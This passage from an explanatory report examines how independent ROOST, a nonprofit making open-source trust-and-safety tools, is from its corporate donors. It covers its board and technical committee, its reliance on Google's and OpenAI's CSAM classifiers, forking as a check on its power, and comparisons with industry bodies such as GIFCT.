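If ROOST closed, its users could keep running Coop and Osprey, whereas Smyte's customers lost their software overnight. Another organisation could also take over the code. The risk would grow over time, as security flaws went unfixed and other systems changed. For example, Coop sends reports to NCMEC through an interface that NCMEC controls, and ROOST plans continuous checks to catch any change that breaks reporting. If nobody ran those checks, a platform might believe it was reporting CSAM, as US law requires, when its reports were incomplete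 or had stopped arriving.

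## How independent is ROOST of its funders?

ROOST calls itself a "global independent nonprofit" in *Safety for Everyone*. Donors could still influence it by holding seats on the bodies that run it, steering what it builds, or supplying services its users depend on. Employees of the founding partners hold a minority of the seats, and no published evidence shows a donor overruling ROOST's staff. The clearest dependence is technical, because Google and OpenAI control the free classifiers that Coop's users need to detect new CSAM.

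### The board

At launch, ROOST named Discord's Clint Smith as chair of its board. Eli Sugarman, the vice-chair, was then at a Schmidt philanthropy. ROOST (2025) announced a fuller board on 22 December, ten months later. By then it had bought Cove's technology, published Osprey and released a model with OpenAI. It has not said whether any of the new directors took part in those decisions.

François introduced seven directors in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* and wrote that the board would "anchor the organization's independence". By June 2026, ROOST listed ten directors: those seven, François, and Smith and Sugarman, who had become co-chairs. Sugarman had moved to the Hewlett Foundation, which paid for much of the work that led to ROOST.

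Only two of the ten directors work for founding partners. They are Smith and Vincent Courson, who works on child safety at Google. Two others have looser links to ROOST's backers. Mark Surman is president of Mozilla, which gave the early seed grant. At the launch, François included Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, when thanking the people of Project Liberty Institute, a founding partner. François did not say what Tang did there, and ROOST's list of directors omits the connection. Including Sugarman, five directors, half the board, have some link to an organisation that backed ROOST or its forerunners.

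Past jobs are weaker evidence of influence, because former employees no longer answer to the company. Megan Smith, another director, was once a vice-president at Google. François, Anne Bertucio, Juliet Shen and ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, also worked there. Google has employed so many safety specialists that ROOST could hardly hire experienced people without hiring some former Google employees.

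Jamil Jaffer is a venture partner at Paladin Capital, where he invests in trust and safety technology. If ROOST gave away a product that one of Paladin's companies sold, his firm could lose money. There is no sign that this has happened.

Charities usually handle such overlaps with a conflict-of-interest policy, which requires directors to disclose outside interests and often to abstain from the vote. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, publishes a *Conflict of Interest Policy* that applies to its directors, officers and key employees. Web searches found no such policy or bylaws from ROOST, though it may have both. Outsiders therefore can't tell how ROOST chooses its directors, how long they serve, or whether a founding partner has a right to nominate one.

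A policy is needed because, if ROOST had to decide whether to keep paying for Osprey or back a rival rules engine, Smith would be co-chairing a discussion of software that his employer built and still uses.

ROOST's Form 990 should help a little, because charities use the form to report whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy and how many of their voting directors are independent. But the IRS's definition of independence mainly concerns payments and business dealings between the charity and the director. A director can donate any amount and still count as independent, so ROOST could truthfully report that most of its directors are independent even if some work for its donors.

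Martin Tisné is not on ROOST's board, but he led AI Collaborative, a founding partner, while serving as an envoy for the Paris summit. Nothing shows that he arranged the French government's endorsement of ROOST, but France was not a fully independent judge of it. In October 2025, ROOST (2025) identified Tisné as chair of the foundation Current AI. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* reports that Current AI launched at the same summit with €400 million. Current AI would be a natural donor to ROOST, though neither has announced a grant.

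### The technical committee

François announced at the launch that Roblox would co-chair a technical advisory committee with Chris DiBona, who had advised ROOST. The current Technical Design Committee seems to be its successor. Its co-chairs are Naren Koneru, who leads safety engineering at Roblox, and Rao, a ROOST employee.

The board appoints this committee, which guides the direction of all ROOST's software. Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* named eight members with 18-month terms. Two of them, Koneru and OpenAI's Sam Toizer, worked for founding partners. Hailey Elizabeth, an engineer, was then at Bluesky, but by June 2026 ROOST listed her employer as Discord, also a founding partner. Her job change gave founding partners' employees a third seat without any decision by ROOST.

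ROOST's rules partly address this problem. Under ROOST's *Project Roles*, people generally contribute to its software as individuals, and their employers have no standing of their own. Each program's maintainers decide which changes to accept. ROOST appoints the first maintainers and can replace them, and the committee can break ties. ROOST publishes the maintainers' names, and teams of maintainers record their decisions publicly, so an outsider could find out who approved a change that helped a donor.

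These rules don't change who pays the engineers. A company that lends three programmers to a project may affect the software more than one that donates money, especially while ROOST has few engineers of its own.

### What ROOST chooses to build

ROOST began with child safety, a subject on which two of its donors, Roblox and Discord, needed to improve their reputations. Both had faced criticism for failing to protect children, according to a caption in Weatherbed's Verge article on the launch, *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI, and Google found new child safety group*. Supporting ROOST lets both companies point to something they are doing about child safety.

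But ROOST had good reason to start there, because many of the reports that platforms must file are poor. ROOST notes that in 2024 more than 8% of the technology industry's reports to NCMEC lacked the information to show where the offence took place or which police force should investigate. An organisation with no corporate donors might well have made the same choice.

Discord has a more specific interest in Osprey, since ROOST planned the program's next features partly around how Discord's analysts work. One is a "shadow mode" that tests a rule on live activity without acting on the results, and another applies rules to past events. Discord will therefore get improvements to its own engine that other donors help pay for. Others will benefit too, and the plan to let people write rules without code should help small teams more than Discord, which has engineers who know the system.

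ROOST decided not to build detection models, although Shen wrote that many users had pleaded for an openly licensed classifier for new CSAM. ROOST agreed that the need was urgent but left the work to others, and said that its choices about what to exclude came from research and "partner conversations". The decision suits Google and OpenAI, which supply classifiers on their own terms.

The decision also has an innocent explanation, because developers need real abuse images to train and test such a classifier, and the law forbids almost everyone to possess them. OpenAI built its classifier with help from NCMEC. A small charity would have struggled to do the same, so the decision is poor evidence of pressure from donors. Still, it leaves small platforms with classifiers that are free of charge but not open.

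ROOST worked more closely with OpenAI on the company's open model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The two organisations released it in October 2025 after months of joint technical work, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025). It became the first model in ROOST's Model Community, which passes developers' feedback to the companies that make the models. OpenAI gained publicity and free testing, and ROOST gained a major release in its first year. ROOST has since promoted Mila's model and connected Coop to Zentropi, a moderation service that is not among its listed backers, so OpenAI did not gain exclusivity.

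ROOST has pressed its donors on transparency. In 2026 François and Rao joined researchers from Hugging Face and Cornell in calling for every child-safety classifier to have a model card, a document that explains how developers built and tested a model and where it performs badly. Coop shows a space for this information beside each outside tool and leaves it blank if the supplier provides none, even if that supplier is a donor.

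OpenAI published a card with its new classifier, and ROOST said no CSAM classifier had come with one before. ROOST praised the company but also repeated the weaknesses OpenAI had disclosed. The classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

ROOST's new study of CSAM detection tools will be a harder test of its independence. If the study covers Google's and OpenAI's products, ROOST will have to publish findings about two founding partners whose employees help govern it. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads the study, sits on the technical committee with Toizer. When she joined, she worked at Thorn, which makes its own detection software. Publishing the method before the results would make it harder for any of these organisations to influence the findings.

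### Google's and OpenAI's services inside Coop

Coop runs on a platform's own servers, but it connects to some detection tools that run elsewhere. If a supplier stopped providing a tool, the platform's loss would depend on whether the platform had its own copy.

| Tool | Supplier | What a platform keeps if the supplier pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| Coop | ROOST | The whole program |
| Osprey | Discord, through ROOST | The whole program |
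| Hasher-Matcher-Actioner | Meta, which is not a listed backer | The program, though it still needs lists of known material from others |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | The copy it has downloaded, without later improvements |
| Content Safety API | Google | Its own records, but not the detector |
| CSAM classifier | OpenAI | Its own records, but not the detector |

Coop is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to its Product Hunt listing, so the first row is secure. Nobody can revoke that licence from a user who follows its terms, so ROOST could apply different conditions only to future versions.

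To use OpenAI's CSAM classifier, released on 16 November 2026, a platform applies to OpenAI and, if approved, sends its images to the company's servers for a score. This removes part of the appeal of running Coop privately, since the images leave the platform's own systems.

The classifier is valuable enough that losing it would hurt. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the classifier would flag about 520 to find the same 200, and moderators would open about 480 fewer harmless images. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new CSAM.

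A platform that lost access would still have its review queue, its hash matching and its connection to NCMEC, but it would have no automatic way to detect new abusive images. If users uploaded 100 abusive images in a month and 70 were copies of catalogued images, hash matching could still catch most of those 70. The other 30 would stay online until somebody noticed them.

OpenAI could cause this without bad motives, for example by starting to charge, tightening its conditions or retiring the model to save money. Even an upgrade could cause trouble by changing how the classifier scores images, because each platform sets the score at which it acts.

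Coop's users would lose only one connection, rather than the whole system that Smyte's customers lost, because ROOST designed Coop to work with other suppliers' tools or with none. A platform could switch to Google's API, but Google is another founding partner and decides who may use it. A paid vendor would avoid that problem, but some platforms cannot afford one.

ROOST also depends on OpenAI. OpenAI requires applicants for its classifier to already have review and reporting tools, which leads small platforms to Coop, and Coop brings OpenAI new users. ROOST would therefore have a reason to avoid quarrelling with OpenAI even if OpenAI never donated again. ROOST and the Tech Coalition are helping to share access to the classifier, but neither has announced that it can overrule OpenAI's rejections.

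The Digital Public Goods Alliance checked Coop for "platform independence" before adding it to its registry. That requirement concerns closed components that a program cannot run without, and Coop can run without Google or OpenAI. The alliance approved Coop a week before OpenAI released its classifier. The approval supports the claim that the Coop console is independent, but a platform using it may still rely on a donor for detection.

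ROOST lets each platform write its own rules, which prevents donors from using ROOST to decide what people may post on other platforms. This safeguard works well with gpt-oss-safeguard, because the platform supplies the policy that the model applies. It is weaker with the CSAM classifier, because OpenAI decided what that model learned to recognise and the platform controls only how it responds to the score.

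### Mixed donors and the right to copy the code

ROOST has administrative control of the repositories that hold its software. If it began to favour a donor, other developers could copy the code and develop it separately. ROOST describes the right to do this as "a very real check" on its own power.

How well the right to fork works as a check depends on who can maintain a fork. Kyodo could copy Coop in minutes but would struggle to maintain it for years. Musubi, which already sells a hosted version of Coop, has a commercial reason to maintain it. Discord is an obvious candidate to maintain a fork of Osprey, since its engineers wrote the original. The right to fork may therefore give a large donor more protection from ROOST than it gives a small platform from the donor.

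ROOST's mix of companies and foundations also offers some protection. In a post for Mozilla at the launch, Surman and Ayah Bdeir argued that this mix gave a broad range of organisations a stake in ROOST's success. Surman later joined the board. The protection depends on how much each donor gave. If nine donors gave equal amounts, ROOST could lose any one of them and keep most of its funding, but if one gave half the money, ROOST would have to listen to it even if it had no seat on the board. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing each donor's share.

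The same pressure will grow as the launch money is spent. A donor that expects ROOST to ask for a second gift can influence its choice of projects without giving instructions, because staff can guess which ones the donor would like.

### How ROOST differs from industry bodies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a useful comparison because Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to work on a similar problem. They later turned it into a separate nonprofit. Member companies sit on its operating board, while a committee of officials and outside experts gives advice. The Tech Coalition has a similar structure. According to its *Our team*, its directors come from its member companies, including a Google employee who chairs the board and employees of Amazon, Snap and Discord.

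ROOST gives companies much less formal power than a membership body does. It has no corporate members, and most of its directors work outside the technology companies that fund it. But without annual membership fees, it has to keep asking for gifts.

GIFCT and ROOST also control different things. GIFCT runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist material, so one company's judgement about a video can lead other companies to remove it. Civil-society groups have complained that outsiders cannot inspect the database for mistakes. ROOST keeps no such database, so a company that captured ROOST would gain influence over software but no direct influence over what other platforms remove. ROOST's software is not entirely separate from such lists, however, because Coop can match uploads against outside ones, and a platform that trusts a list accepts the decisions of whoever compiled it.

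### Criticism, and the argument about regulation

Few people have published criticism of ROOST, and web searches found no one accusing a donor of controlling it. Khan came closest in a broadly favourable article in March 2025, warning that participants might bring competing priorities and that open-source projects can suffer from misaligned incentives. Khan also thought the absence of Meta, Reddit and Snap could stop ROOST from setting common standards.

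Even this mild criticism came from within ROOST's professional network. Khan worked at the Institute for Security and Technology, where Sugarman now sits on the board. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that the Knight Foundation funds both it and ROOST. There is no reason to think either connection changed what Khan wrote. But when a field is small and has few funders, fewer people can criticise a funder without risk to themselves.

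A broader objection to industry-funded safety work is that voluntary projects help companies avoid regulation. No critic appears to have made this argument about ROOST, though one supporter came close to it while praising the project. Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, an open-source advocacy group, told Tech.eu that governing AI through open tools was "the only plausible route" to safety that still allowed innovation, and contrasted it with the EU's "cumbersome and complex AI Act".

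ROOST's own position is different. When it released Coop 1.0, it wrote that regulation may set the standard and open-source software is how most of the internet will meet it. In November 2026 it warned that stricter rules without better tools could leave only the largest companies able to comply. A company that opposed a new law could quote that warning as a reason for delay. A legislator could cite Coop to argue against delay, since a free reporting tool makes it harder for small platforms to claim they can't afford to comply. Both uses are inferences, and I found no documented example of either.

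Lawfare published a more general argument against relying on voluntary bodies, using the example of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. ROOST also lacks these, but it does not claim to police anyone. The comparison would matter if governments began to accept a donation to ROOST, or the use of its tools, as proof that a platform was safe. Using the tools does not prove this, because a platform can install Coop and still employ too few moderators to read what it flags.
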